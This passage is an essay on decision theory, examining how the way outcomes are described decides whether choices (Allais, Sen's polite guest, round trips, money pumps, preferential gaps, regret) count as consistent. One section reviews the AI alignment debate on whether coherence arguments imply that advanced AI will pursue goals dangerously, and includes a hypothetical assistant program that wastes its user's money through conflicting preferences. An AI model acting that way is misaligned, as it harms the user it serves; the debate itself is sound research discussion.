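Varian argued that when economists check whether someone's purchases of a few goods are consistent, they are really testing separability, the assumption that her ranking of those goods doesn't depend on anything else in her utility function. The Allais pair likewise tests the axioms together with the assumption that a sum of money has the same utility in both problems.

### Finer and coarser descriptions

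Tagging is an extreme case of refinement, which means splitting one outcome into several. There are usually many descriptions in between, and a simple lemma connects them: *if a record is EU-consistent under one description, it is EU-consistent under every refinement of that description.*

If a utility function u fits the record under the coarse description, we can construct one that fits under the finer description by giving each fine outcome the utility of the coarse outcome it came from. For example, if "orange" has a utility of 3, then "fresh orange" and "overripe orange" both get 3. The probability of a coarse outcome is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so every lottery has the same expected utility as before. Each chosen lottery therefore still has a higher expected utility than the rejected one.

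Suppose the analyst considers a range of descriptions admissible, including a finest one, which refines all the others, and a coarsest one, which all the others refine. If the record fails under the finest, it fails under all of them, and he can call the agent inconsistent without knowing which description is right. If it passes under the coarsest, it passes under all of them, and he can say that the agent has shown no inconsistency so far. If it fails under the coarsest but passes under the finest, the record alone doesn't settle whether the agent has been consistent. Beatriz's trades are an example of this last case if the analyst considers both a description by kind and a description by kind and freshness.

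If tagged outcomes are admissible, the finest description always passes. The analyst can then never reach the first verdict, whatever the agent does.

Merging outcomes can make the chosen and rejected lotteries identical, as when an analyst counts pieces of fruit and sees Beatriz swap six for six. No utility function makes a lottery strictly better than itself, so if the analyst treats the swap as a strict choice, the record fails and the verdicts above hold without exception. But Lim and Strzalecki allow only pairs of different lotteries in a dataset, and most analysts wouldn't see the swap as a choice at all. An analyst who leaves such choices out can miss a real violation, so he can't rely on a pass under the coarsest description.

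Even so, a coarse description can hide a conflict only by erasing every choice in it. A conflict is a set of choices whose difference vectors average to zero under some positive weights. Merging outcomes adds together some entries of each vector, so the merged vectors still average to zero under the same weights. Erased choices become zero vectors, so any remaining choices still conflict. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If the analyst merges A and B, the first choice disappears, but the other two become opposite choices between "A or B" and C. He has to merge all three outcomes to hide the cycle.

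Baccelli and Mongin remark that people who defend the axioms by redescribing outcomes never seem to have tried coarser descriptions. By the lemma, they had no reason to, because merging outcomes cannot make a failing record pass except by erasing choices, and it can make a passing record fail.

The two kinds of error are therefore asymmetric. For example, suppose an agent chooses an umbrella over a sun hat on a rainy Monday, then the hat over the umbrella on a sunny Tuesday. The table gives four combinations of what the agent distinguishes and what the analyst records. In each one, the agent's utility function depends on everything the agent distinguishes.

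| The agent distinguishes | The analyst records | Result | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and weather | Item only | Fails | No, the description created a violation |
| Item only | "One accessory" | Both choices disappear, so it passes | No, the description hid a violation |
| Item only | Item and weather | Passes | No, the description hid a violation |
| Item and weather | Item, weather and temperature | Passes | Yes |

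A description that is too coarse can create a violation or hide one, while one that is too fine can only hide one, because a consistent agent passes under its own description and, by the lemma, under any refinement of it. The agent's visible behaviour is the same in all four rows, so no one can tell from the record of Monday and Tuesday that it changed its mind for no reason in the second and third.

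Some descriptions are neither finer nor coarser than the agent's own. Alphonso's division of fruit by kind is an example if Beatriz cares only about freshness. An analyst who isn't sure which division is hers can list kind and freshness together, as the right-hand column of her table did. This refines both divisions, so she will pass if she is consistent under either. Combining more divisions makes him less likely to judge a consistent agent inconsistent, but it also lets more inconsistent agents pass.

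### If more money must be better

An analyst might reasonably reject the first set of tagged utilities for the Allais pair because it gives 500 a lower utility than 100. Suppose all the outcomes are sums of money, and he requires that, among outcomes with the same tag, larger sums have higher utilities. He still allows the utilities to change from one occasion to the next.

With this restriction, only the choice of a stochastically dominated lottery can prove an agent irrational. Lottery q stochastically dominates lottery p if, for every sum of money, q gives at least as high a chance as p of winning that sum or more, and for some sum a higher chance. For example, an 11% chance of 100 dominates a 10% chance of 100.

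To see why nothing else counts, list the sums in increasing order and think of utility as a staircase. The agent gets the utility of the lowest sum for certain. It gets each further step with the probability of winning enough to reach it. So if p is the chosen lottery, q the rejected one, and P(k) and Q(k) their chances of reaching step k, the advantage of p in expected utility is

Σ (P(k) − Q(k))·(height of step k).

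Every step has a positive height. If q dominates p, no difference P(k) − Q(k) is positive and at least one is negative, so the total is negative and no increasing utility function fits the choice. If q doesn't dominate p, then p has a better chance than q of reaching some step. The analyst can then make the total positive by making that step very high and all the others very low. Since each occasion has its own tag, he can choose a different step to make high each time.

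In the first Allais problem, the chosen option guarantees at least 100, while the gamble does so with probability 0.99. The analyst therefore assigns a large utility gain to moving from nothing to 100 and a small one to moving from 100 to 500. In the second problem, the chosen lottery has the better chance of reaching 500, so the analyst makes the gain from 100 to 500 larger. The more sensible utilities above work this way. Neither problem contains a dominated lottery, so any other pair of answers would pass too.

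The restriction is mild. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), economists commonly impose it because they read the choice of a dominated lottery as an error rather than an attitude to risk. But it is still an assumption about what the agent wants. An agent that preferred less money could satisfy all four vNM axioms and consistently choose dominated lotteries.

Few people fail a test based on dominance alone. *Revealed Convex Preference* reports an experiment with 37 choice problems in which the choices of 100 out of 103 people fitted some preference that respects stochastic dominance. The test didn't require expected utility, but it required one preference for all the problems, which is more than the tagged description requires. When the preference also had to respect second-order stochastic dominance, which rules out a taste for risk, only 20 people passed. This stricter test has more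 power, but people who like risk can fail it without violating any vNM axiom.

Assuming that more money is better rules out many more choices if a sum of money has the same utility on every occasion. Suppose an agent takes an even chance of 40 or 5 over a certain 15, and later takes a certain 14 over an even chance of 41 or 6. No sum appears twice, so some utility function fits both choices. But the second gamble is better than the first and its alternative is worse, so no increasing utility function fits them. Lim and Strzalecki found conflicts of this general kind in choices13k, although they had found no violations of expected utility alone. Using each person's more frequent answers, they found a conflict in 414 of the 2,035 people whose questions could have exposed one. If the analyst tags the outcomes by occasion, 14 on one occasion need not be worth less than 15 on another, and these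 conflicts disappear.

*Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis* (Border, 1992) connects dominance with expected utility more closely, by showing that a choice function is either consistent with expected utility or dominated in advance for some prior over the problems the agent may face. Suppose a fair coin decides which Allais problem the agent will face, and the agent makes the usual choice in each even though it costs a penny. Its choices give it a 50% chance of 99.99 and a 5% chance of 499.99. The opposite choices would have given it a 50% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 500, so each prize would have been a penny larger and just as likely. This comparison combines winnings from both problems, so it too depends on treating 100 in the first problem and 100 in the second as the same outcome.

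## Apparent reversals, cycles and money losses

An analyst can easily dismiss the tagged utilities for the Allais pair, but has more trouble with agents that break a consistency condition for a reason the analyst would accept if he knew it. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen used such cases to argue that the idea of internally consistent choice is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the agent's aims, values or norms.

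### The polite guest

A plate holds a small slice of cake and a medium one, and the guest who chooses first takes the small one. When the plate also holds a large slice, she takes the medium one. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, she has broken the contraction property, which economists also call Chernoff's condition or property α:

If an agent chooses x from a menu, it also chooses x from any smaller menu made by removing some of the other options.

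Anyone who takes the option with the highest utility will still take it when other options are removed, because removing them can't make it worse. The guest's choices require u(medium) > u(small) when there are three slices and u(small) > u(medium) when there are two.

Sen's explanation is that she is too polite to take the largest slice. Baccelli and Mongin give two ways to include this in the outcomes. The analyst can add what she leaves for the other guest, or describe the slices by rank instead of size. Her choices are in bold.

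| Description | Two slices | Three slices |
|---|---|---|
| Size | **small**; medium | small; **medium**; large |
| Size and leftovers | **small, leaving medium**; medium, leaving small | small, leaving medium and large; **medium, leaving small and large**; large, leaving small and medium |
| Rank | **second-largest**; largest | smallest; **second-largest**; largest |

Baccelli and Mongin raise their usual objection, that the contraction property now holds only because it never applies. This is true if the outcomes include the leftovers, because the two menus then have no outcome in common and the guest could have taken any slice from either plate without violating it. But it doesn't seem true if the outcomes are ranks, since both outcomes on the two-slice menu also appear on the three-slice menu. The guest took the second-largest of three, so the property requires her to take the second-largest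 of two, and she does. The analyst can also predict what she will take from a plate of four. Describing the slices by rank is close to the kind of redescription that Baccelli and Mongin prefer.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, propose a general method in which the analyst treats taking an option from one menu and taking it from another as the same outcome unless they differ in a feature that matters to the agent's criterion. They apply it to cases such as another of Sen's guests, who takes a pear from a tray with several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two. For this guest, taking one of two apples is presumably the same as taking one of five, while taking the last apple is different. The same outcome can therefore recur on different menus, and he can still contradict himself, for example by taking an apple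 when there are two and a pear when there are five.

But the analyst can't tell from the choices which criterion to use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that the guest's rule might cover only apples, or that he might defer to older people at the table when the fruit is a mango. If the analyst treats every difference between menus as important, each menu gets its own utilities, and the agent can contradict itself only by choosing differently from the same menu.

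*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) leaves the options as they are and adds a separate norm that forbids some of them on each menu. The agent chooses among the rest. Baccelli and Mongin adapt the contraction property so that it compares only the permitted options. Suppose the polite guest takes the third-smallest of four slices, and the host then removes the second-smallest. The norm still permits the slice she took, so she should take it again. If she takes the smallest instead, good manners don't explain it. But this test works only if the analyst knows the norm. If he may suppose any norm, he can say that each menu's norm forbade everything except what the agent took.

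### The wary visitor

In Sen's other case, an acquaintance invites a woman to his home for tea, and she decides to go. When he mentions that she could have cocaine instead, she decides not to. This also breaks the contraction property, because she chooses to stay away when the menu includes cocaine but not when cocaine is removed from it. Baccelli and Mongin redescribe the options so that having tea when the host offers only tea is different from having tea when he also offers cocaine.

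Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the menu plays a different part in this case, because it only gave the visitor information. Her concern is about what kind of person she has tea with, and she could explain that without mentioning any menu, whereas nobody can state the rule about the largest slice without mentioning the other slices. They give an older example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book, in which a customer orders fish when the choices are steak and fish. When he learns that the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, he orders steak, because he thinks that only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs and that only good restaurants know how to cook steak.

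When a menu carries information, one utility function that doesn't depend on the menu can explain both choices. Suppose the visitor's utility is 0 for staying at home, 1 for tea with a host who doesn't use cocaine, and −4 for tea with one who does. If she thinks there is a 10% chance he uses it, going has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5, so she goes. After he offers her cocaine, she is sure he uses it, and going has an expected utility of −4, so she stays at home. The analyst recorded tea as a certain outcome, but for her it was a lottery whose probabilities changed when the host made his offer.

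If the host invites her again the following week and mentions only tea, she remembers the cocaine and declines. Under Baccelli and Mongin's redescription, this refusal is a new contradiction, because she earlier accepted the same outcome, tea when tea is the only offer. If the outcomes include what the host is like, all three choices make sense. But the polite guest would take the small slice again if the large one disappeared, so an analyst can tell the two mechanisms apart by offering the original menu again. He could also have a mutual friend tell the visitor about her host before the first invitation. She would then decline it, while no further fact about the cake would change what the polite guest takes.

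Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that redescriptions like these remove the inconsistency but don't answer Sen's main point. The analyst knew to add rank in one case and the host's habits in the other because he had already guessed what the agent cared about.

### A round trip at $50 a leg

A sequence of choices raises further problems, because each choice changes the situation in which the agent makes the next. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) imagines an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are cities and each trip shows a strict preference for the destination, no utility function fits all three choices.

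Suppose the traveller starts with $300, and the outcomes also include her money. Her choices then require

u(San Francisco, $300) < u(San Jose, $250) < u(Berkeley, $200) < u(San Francisco, $150).

The first and last outcomes are different, so this is a contradiction only if we also assume that she would rather have $300 than $150 in the same city.

These inequalities compare only the two places on each leg, but a traveller who plans ahead might go to San Jose only to get to Berkeley. Ngo's definition of coherence for world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at a single instant, allows for this. Each world-state has a fixed value, and the utility of being in it is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. The agent is coherent if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Even with planning, the round trip is incoherent if she could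 have stayed put, the value of a day in each city never changes, and she dislikes paying fares. At some point she was in a city at least as valuable as the other two, and staying there would have been at least as good as going anywhere else, even before counting the fare she would have saved.

But a day in San Francisco might not always have the same value. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that the circle makes sense for someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose, because her ranking of the three cities depends on the day.

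Ngo's other definition makes each outcome a whole history of the universe, so no behaviour is inconsistent. The analyst can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent makes exactly the recorded choices, and 0 to every other history. Each rejected option can lead only to histories in which the agent took that option, so its expected utility is 0. Each chosen option had some chance of leading to what actually happened, so its expected utility is above 0.

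Treating whole histories as outcomes works like tagging, since a history already includes the occasion of every choice. But people do care about histories. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. A snapshot of the world in one year may contain no evidence of whether anyone read the book in an earlier year, and so may not show whether she has succeeded. Another example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is a musician who wants to play a whole song. He would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. An analyst who allows only snapshots as outcomes may judge both of them inconsistent when they are pursuing what they want.

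Snapshots don't give the analyst a usable test anyway, because if he describes them exactly, they never recur. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is slightly older, she has new memories and the sun has moved. Ngo's example is someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Only the second offer leads to a state in which he has an ice cream and remembers refusing one, so his choices can be consistent even though most of us would call them inconsistent. Differences in memory are sometimes important, as they would be if the traveller went to Berkeley to find out whether she would like living there and came home knowing.

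The verdict on the round trip therefore depends on what the analyst counts as an outcome:

| Outcome | Can one utility function explain the trip? |
|---|---|
| City | No |
| City and money | Only if having less money can be better |
| City, money and day of the week | Yes, if she travels on different days |
| Exact state of the world | Yes |
| Whole history | Yes |

To find a violation, the analyst has to ignore some differences between the start and the end of the trip, such as the position of the sun, and assume that the traveller ignores them too.

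### What a lost penny proves

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. When he is about to get a mushroom slice, he pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy does strictly better, in this case keeping the original slice and the penny.

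Arbital's version of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that circular preferences waste time even when nobody profits from them. It repeats Steve Omohundro's point that someone with circular preferences among Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose will spend a lot of time in taxis. The argument doesn't determine which topping anyone should prefer, because any of the six ways to rank three toppings without ties would stop the money pump.

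Yudkowsky tells us what the customer prefers, but an analyst who sees only the trades has to assume that the last slice is the same outcome as the first, that the customer would rather keep the penny, and that his tastes didn't change in between. Without these assumptions, the analyst can't tell a money pump from an ordinary purchase. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) imagines an airline telling a customer that it has money-pumped her because she paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer isn't worried, since she wanted to visit Paris and then come back.

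Suppose one traveller enjoys arriving in a different city and would pay up to $60 for each arrival. Another has circular preferences among three cities and would also pay up to $60 for each move. Each pays $150 in total to visit all three cities and return to where she started. By her own valuation, the first has gained $30, while the second has lost $150 for nothing. The analyst can't distinguish them by varying the fare, because both accept each leg below $60 and refuse it above $60.

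The analyst could learn more by offering the entire round trip for $150 as a single option, with staying at home as the alternative. The traveller who likes arriving will accept, because three arrivals are worth $180 to her. The other will refuse if he cares only about where he ends up and how much money he has left. A love of arriving can't explain why someone would accept every leg but refuse the whole trip. This still doesn't prove a violation, since he may dislike committing in advance. To rule that out, the analyst has to assume that a trip booked leg by leg is the same outcome as one booked all at once.

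A violation doesn't have to cost money either. If taxis are free, the traveller with circular preferences can ride around all day without spending anything. He wastes his time, but an analyst who checks only his bank balance will find nothing wrong. The analyst therefore needs to know what the agent values to tell whether it has lost anything.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

These questions became part of a dispute about advanced AI. Yudkowsky had argued that agents which violate the axioms behave in self-defeating ways, and that strong enough optimisation should remove any violations that humans could easily foresee. He concluded that we should not expect to predict any particular inconsistency in a highly optimised agent. Many people took arguments like this, known as coherence arguments, to show that advanced AI would pursue goals and would be dangerous if its goals differed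 from ours.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. A robot that only twitches on the ground does so if its utility function assigns 1 to the twitch it in fact makes, given the history so far, and 0 to anything else. Shah wrote that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is "not very interesting" when outcomes are histories of the universe. The theorem can be more informative when outcomes are world-states, but world-states leave out some of what people care about, and there is no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would be defined over them.

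Ngo broadly agreed with Shah in the post about the traveller. He added that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so a cycle might just show that the agent has changed. He did not put much weight on this for advanced AI, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more reason it has to keep its utility function. His larger objection was that the standard arguments don't support Yudkowsky's prediction once it is narrow enough to rule anything out. To do that, the prediction has to mean that agents will look consistent when we classify outcomes by the features that humans find important, leaving out features that extend over time. Ngo preferred to ask whether an agent is goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the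 general argument.

Grace disagreed with Shah's conclusion for two reasons. First, coherence arguments can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if they don't make any behaviour impossible. Second, an agent whose behaviour fits a utility function may still be inconsistent, because consistency depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. If the twitching robot has conflicting preferences, and can notice and correct them, it has a reason to change even though its twitching fits some utility function.

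Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes he can't attend. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the program enjoys agreeing to things. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards and has a reason to stop.

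Grace thinks that correcting such conflicts usually produces something close to what the agent wanted before. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting some exact sequence of trades. But if it consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, it has no internal conflict and no reason of its own to change. If the agent is an AI, its owner might still want to change it. If he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better.

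This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every agent is consistent because its behaviour fits some utility function, but it doesn't make consistency easier to verify from choices. The gym purchases fit both a consistent agent and a confused one, and Grace tells them apart by stipulating what the program prefers.

Ngo made a similar complaint in a comment on Grace's post. Grace had suggested that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. Ngo replied that this still defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's criticism still applies. He compared utility to the "health points" of computer game characters, who die when their points reach zero. We might prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health, but we can't find a patient's number by examining him. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that such a number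 would still be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought it would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

Grace had anticipated part of this with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but someone could discover the difference by talking to the passengers. So an internal conflict can be a real fact about an agent even when it doesn't show in its behaviour. The example doesn't establish what to look for inside an agent whose parts we can't interview.

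Shah replied that Grace had misread his target, which was the claim that a very intelligent agent must care about something because rationality requires it. He thought the argument worked if we assume that an agent cares about something reasonably simple, but that this already assumes the agent is goal-directed. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence might push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones, though neither knew how hard. The title of Shah's post now uses "entail", as Rob Bensinger suggested in the same discussion, because people often use "imply" for something that is only probable.

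Grace summarised the exchange in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which accepts that a coherent agent could have produced any history of behaviour. Shah said the summary looked good to him. They remained uncertain about what kinds of agent people will build and how strongly such agents will tend to become consistent.

### When an agent wavers

An agent that takes A over B on one occasion and B over A on the next may be indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley's *there are no coherence theorems* describes another possibility, a preferential gap, in which the agent finds neither option at least as good as the other. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap violates completeness.

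A small bonus distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, much as the penny did with Beatriz, because anyone who is indifferent will take the option that comes with the bonus. But suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she still has no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, she has a preferential gap.

This test requires knowing the outcomes. Suppose the owner of the album has complete preferences but wants the album more when her sister is visiting and the egg more when she isn't, each time by far more than a dollar. An analyst who doesn't know about the sister will see the owner waver, and keep wavering after he adds the dollar.

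| What she is like | Choices between egg and album | After a dollar is added to the egg |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | May vary | Always the egg |
| Has a preferential gap | May vary | May still vary |
| Cares whether her sister is visiting | Vary with the visits | Still vary with the visits |

If the analyst finds out about the visits and they predict every choice, he has good reason to prefer the explanation in the last row. If he finds nothing that predicts her choices, he can't conclude that there is a gap, because he may have missed something that does predict them.

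A preferential gap can also lead to a loss. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. If she had a gap between the album and each version of the egg, neither swap went against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang. If the analyst knows what the outcomes are and that she would rather have the dollar, the two swaps prove a violation of the axioms. If her preferences were complete and transitive, the album would have to be at least as good as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as good as the album, so the egg minus a dollar would be at least as good as the egg. But if her sister arrived before the first swap and left before the second, both swaps may have given the agent exactly what she wanted.

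Thornley argues that an agent with gaps can avoid such losses by never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. So after trading the egg for the album, she would refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

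The policy makes her preferential gaps harder to detect. Suppose that on another day nobody has offered her the egg, and she takes the egg minus a dollar over the album. An analyst who lists only the objects and the money sees her make opposite choices from the same menu. But he could treat the egg minus a dollar as a worse outcome when she has already turned down the egg, perhaps because it would remind her of the dollar she lost. Her choices then fit complete preferences over these more finely described outcomes, although she has a preferential gap and follows a policy for handling it.

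## Apparent failures of independence and continuity

Most of the reversals above involve no risk. When risk is present, describing outcomes without saying how they came about can make a sensible agent appear to violate independence. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than simply give it to either one. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) had used a similar case about a social planner.

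### The mother's coin

Suppose the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", and the mother is indifferent between them. Mixing each with an equal chance of "Ben gets the treat" turns the first into the coin toss and the second into Ben getting the treat for certain. Independence requires her to be indifferent between these mixtures too, but she prefers the toss.

Her choices also fail Fishburn's condition, because the vector for choosing the toss over Abbie, (−½, ½), and the vector for choosing it over Ben, (½, −½), sum to zero.

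The analyst can remove the apparent failure by distinguishing "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" from "Abbie gets it because her mother picked her", and likewise for Ben. If the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to either child getting the treat after a toss and 0 to either getting it by the mother's decision, then the toss has an expected utility of 1 and picking either child has a utility of 0. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the mother would rather pick Ben than Abbie if she had to pick. Raising the utility of picking Ben to 0.1 represents this preference.

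Suppose Abbie wins the toss, and Ben asks for another, arguing that his mother has just preferred a toss to giving Abbie the treat. His mother refuses. If the outcomes specify only which child gets the treat, she has made opposite choices from the same menu. Under the finer description, Abbie can now get the treat after a fair toss with or without a second one, so the mother may be indifferent to tossing again. But if she would pay a penny to avoid a second toss, the analyst has to distinguish the outcomes further, perhaps by whether she respected or ignored the result of a toss.

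*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with independence. It adds that five leading economic theories of fairness don't capture the concern for fair chances when economists extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities. An economist using one of these theories would have to call the mother inconsistent or say that she cares about something the theory leaves out.

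People sometimes randomize for reasons other than fairness. Experimenters often find that people choose a mixture of two lotteries over both of the originals. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) considers three explanations: people strictly prefer to mix, they choose with some random error, or they are unsure what they prefer. In an experiment designed to separate these explanations, fewer than 15% of the observations fitted a preference for mixing.

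The finer description also creates a problem, because the vNM axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including an even chance of "Abbie gets it because her mother picked her" and "Ben gets it because his mother picked him". But if a coin decides who gets the treat, the mother didn't pick anyone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that such a lottery is logically impossible, so we can hardly expect her to compare it with anything else. The analyst can assign it an expected utility, but he can't offer it to her, and he can't measure her utilities by asking which lotteries she finds equally good. Her recorded choices are EU-consistent, but it is doubtful that she has the complete preferences the theorem requires.

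Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in the 1960s that avoids impossible lotteries by ranking propositions instead. If α and β can't both be true, the value V of "α or β" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities P:

V(α or β) = [P(α)V(α) + P(β)V(β)] / [P(α) + P(β)].

"The mother picked Abbie or the mother picked Ben" is a possible proposition, so the mother can have an attitude to it. But *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) explains that preferences between propositions don't generally fix one probability function and one utility scale, whereas preferences in standard theories do. Preferences between propositions are also harder to observe, since a person can toss a coin or pick a child but can't simply choose that one proposition or the other will be true.

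### Two kinds of nothing

The same method works on the Allais pair, in which the agent chooses a guaranteed 100 in the first problem and a 10% chance of 500 in the second. We can split the outcome "0" into plain 0 and "0 after refusing a guaranteed 100", which only the gamble in the first problem can produce. Let the utilities be 1 for 500, 0.9 for 100, 0 for plain 0 and −0.2 for 0 after refusing a guaranteed 100.

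| | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 100 for certain | **0.9** |
| The three-way gamble | 0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.899 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 0.10 × 1 = **0.1** |

The chosen option is ahead by 0.001 each time. This description constrains the agent more than tagging every outcome with its occasion does, because 500, 100 and plain 0 have the same utilities in both problems. If 100 has utility v, the second choice requires v to be below 10/11, and the first requires the bad 0 to be more than 10 − 11v below plain 0. That gap must exceed 0.1 if v is 0.9, and 4.5 if v is 0.5. With v at 0.5, having refused the certain 100 would have to matter more than 4.5 times as much as the difference between winning 500 and winning nothing. An analyst might believe a gap of just over 0.1 but find one above 4.5 absurd.

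The analyst can also test the description with a problem in which nothing is certain. One option is a 99% chance of 100, and the other gives a 10% chance of 500, an 88% chance of 100 and a 2% chance of nothing. The shift in probability between them is the same as in the Allais problems. If the agent minds only about refusing a *certain* 100, it should take the second option, just as it took the 10% chance of 500. With the utilities above, the second option has an expected utility of 0.892, and the first has 0.891. If the agent takes the 99% chance instead, this redescription fails, and the analyst has to try a broader one, such as "0 after refusing a very likely 100".

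But it isn't obvious what makes the bad 0 bad. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* first suggests frustration, since an agent who had a 99% chance of winning something will be more upset to get nothing than one who had a 19% chance. It then describes someone near the end of his life choosing lotteries for his children. The draw will happen after his death, and nobody will tell the children about it. He might make the same choices even though nobody will be frustrated. He may dislike taking a risk he could have avoided, in which case the analyst should add "having taken an avoidable risk" to the outcome.

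That dislike should apply to every outcome of the first gamble, including the 500. If it lowers the utility of each outcome by 0.002 and there is only one kind of 0, the gamble's expected utility is again 0.899. So the two Allais choices can't distinguish an agent that would feel awful one time in a hundred from an agent that slightly dislikes every avoidable risk. The analyst can distinguish them by offering a choice between a certain 100 and a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 500. The first agent will take the gamble, since it can't pay less than 100. The second will refuse it, because the chance of 500 adds only 0.001 to the expected utility and the dislike subtracts 0.002, which leaves 0.899 against 0.9 for the certain 100.

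Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, objects to including certainty in the outcomes. Certainty is a property of the whole option, because it depends on what the option would give in every possible case, while an outcome is what the agent gets in one of them. Faria thinks it is better to represent such concerns as a separate part of the theory, but accepts that no argument can show that putting them in the outcomes is mistaken.

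### Regret and disappointment

In a more specific objection, Baccelli and Mongin consider replacing a phrase like "0 with regret" with a worked-out theory of regret, and conclude that no such theory can both produce the Allais choices and save the independence axiom.

To state the objection, suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, and its number determines the prize:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
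|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The three-way gamble | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The two options in each problem pay the same on balls 12 to 100. Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle is about cases like this:

If two options give the same outcome in some states of the world, replacing that shared outcome with another shared outcome doesn't change which option the agent prefers.

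The agent must therefore take the 100 side in both problems or the 500 side in both. The sure-thing principle resembles independence, but it applies to options that assign outcomes to states, such as the number on the ball, whereas a vNM lottery only gives the probabilities of outcomes. Philosophers often treat the two principles as interchangeable. Mongin and Baccelli object because defending the sure-thing principle would not by itself defend independence.

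Regret compares what the agent got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. If the agent refuses a certain 100 and draws ball 11, it misses out on 100. But if it takes the 10% chance of 500 in the second problem and draws ball 11, it also misses out on 100. The possible regrets are the same in both problems:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after taking the 100 side | u(500) − u(100) | 0 | 0 |
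| Regret after taking the 500 side | 0 | u(100) − u(0) | 0 |

An agent that minimizes its largest possible regret compares u(500) − u(100) with u(100) − u(0). With the utilities above, these are 0.1 and 0.9, so it takes the 100 side both times. It obeys the sure-thing principle, so it doesn't make the Allais choices.

That rule depends only on the worst case. Weighting regrets by their probabilities doesn't help, because the regrets and their probabilities are the same in both problems. But Baccelli and Mongin note an exception when separate draws determine the outcomes of the two options, as in a theory by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Suppose, for example, that the agent squares each possible difference in utility between the options, multiplies it by its probability and counts the result in favour of the option with the higher utility in that case.

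| | Score for the 100 side | Score for the 500 side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | 0.0081 | 0.0010 | 100 |
| Second problem, one draw | 0.0081 | 0.0010 | 11% chance of 100 |
| Second problem, separate draws | 0.0802 | 0.0891 | 10% chance of 500 |

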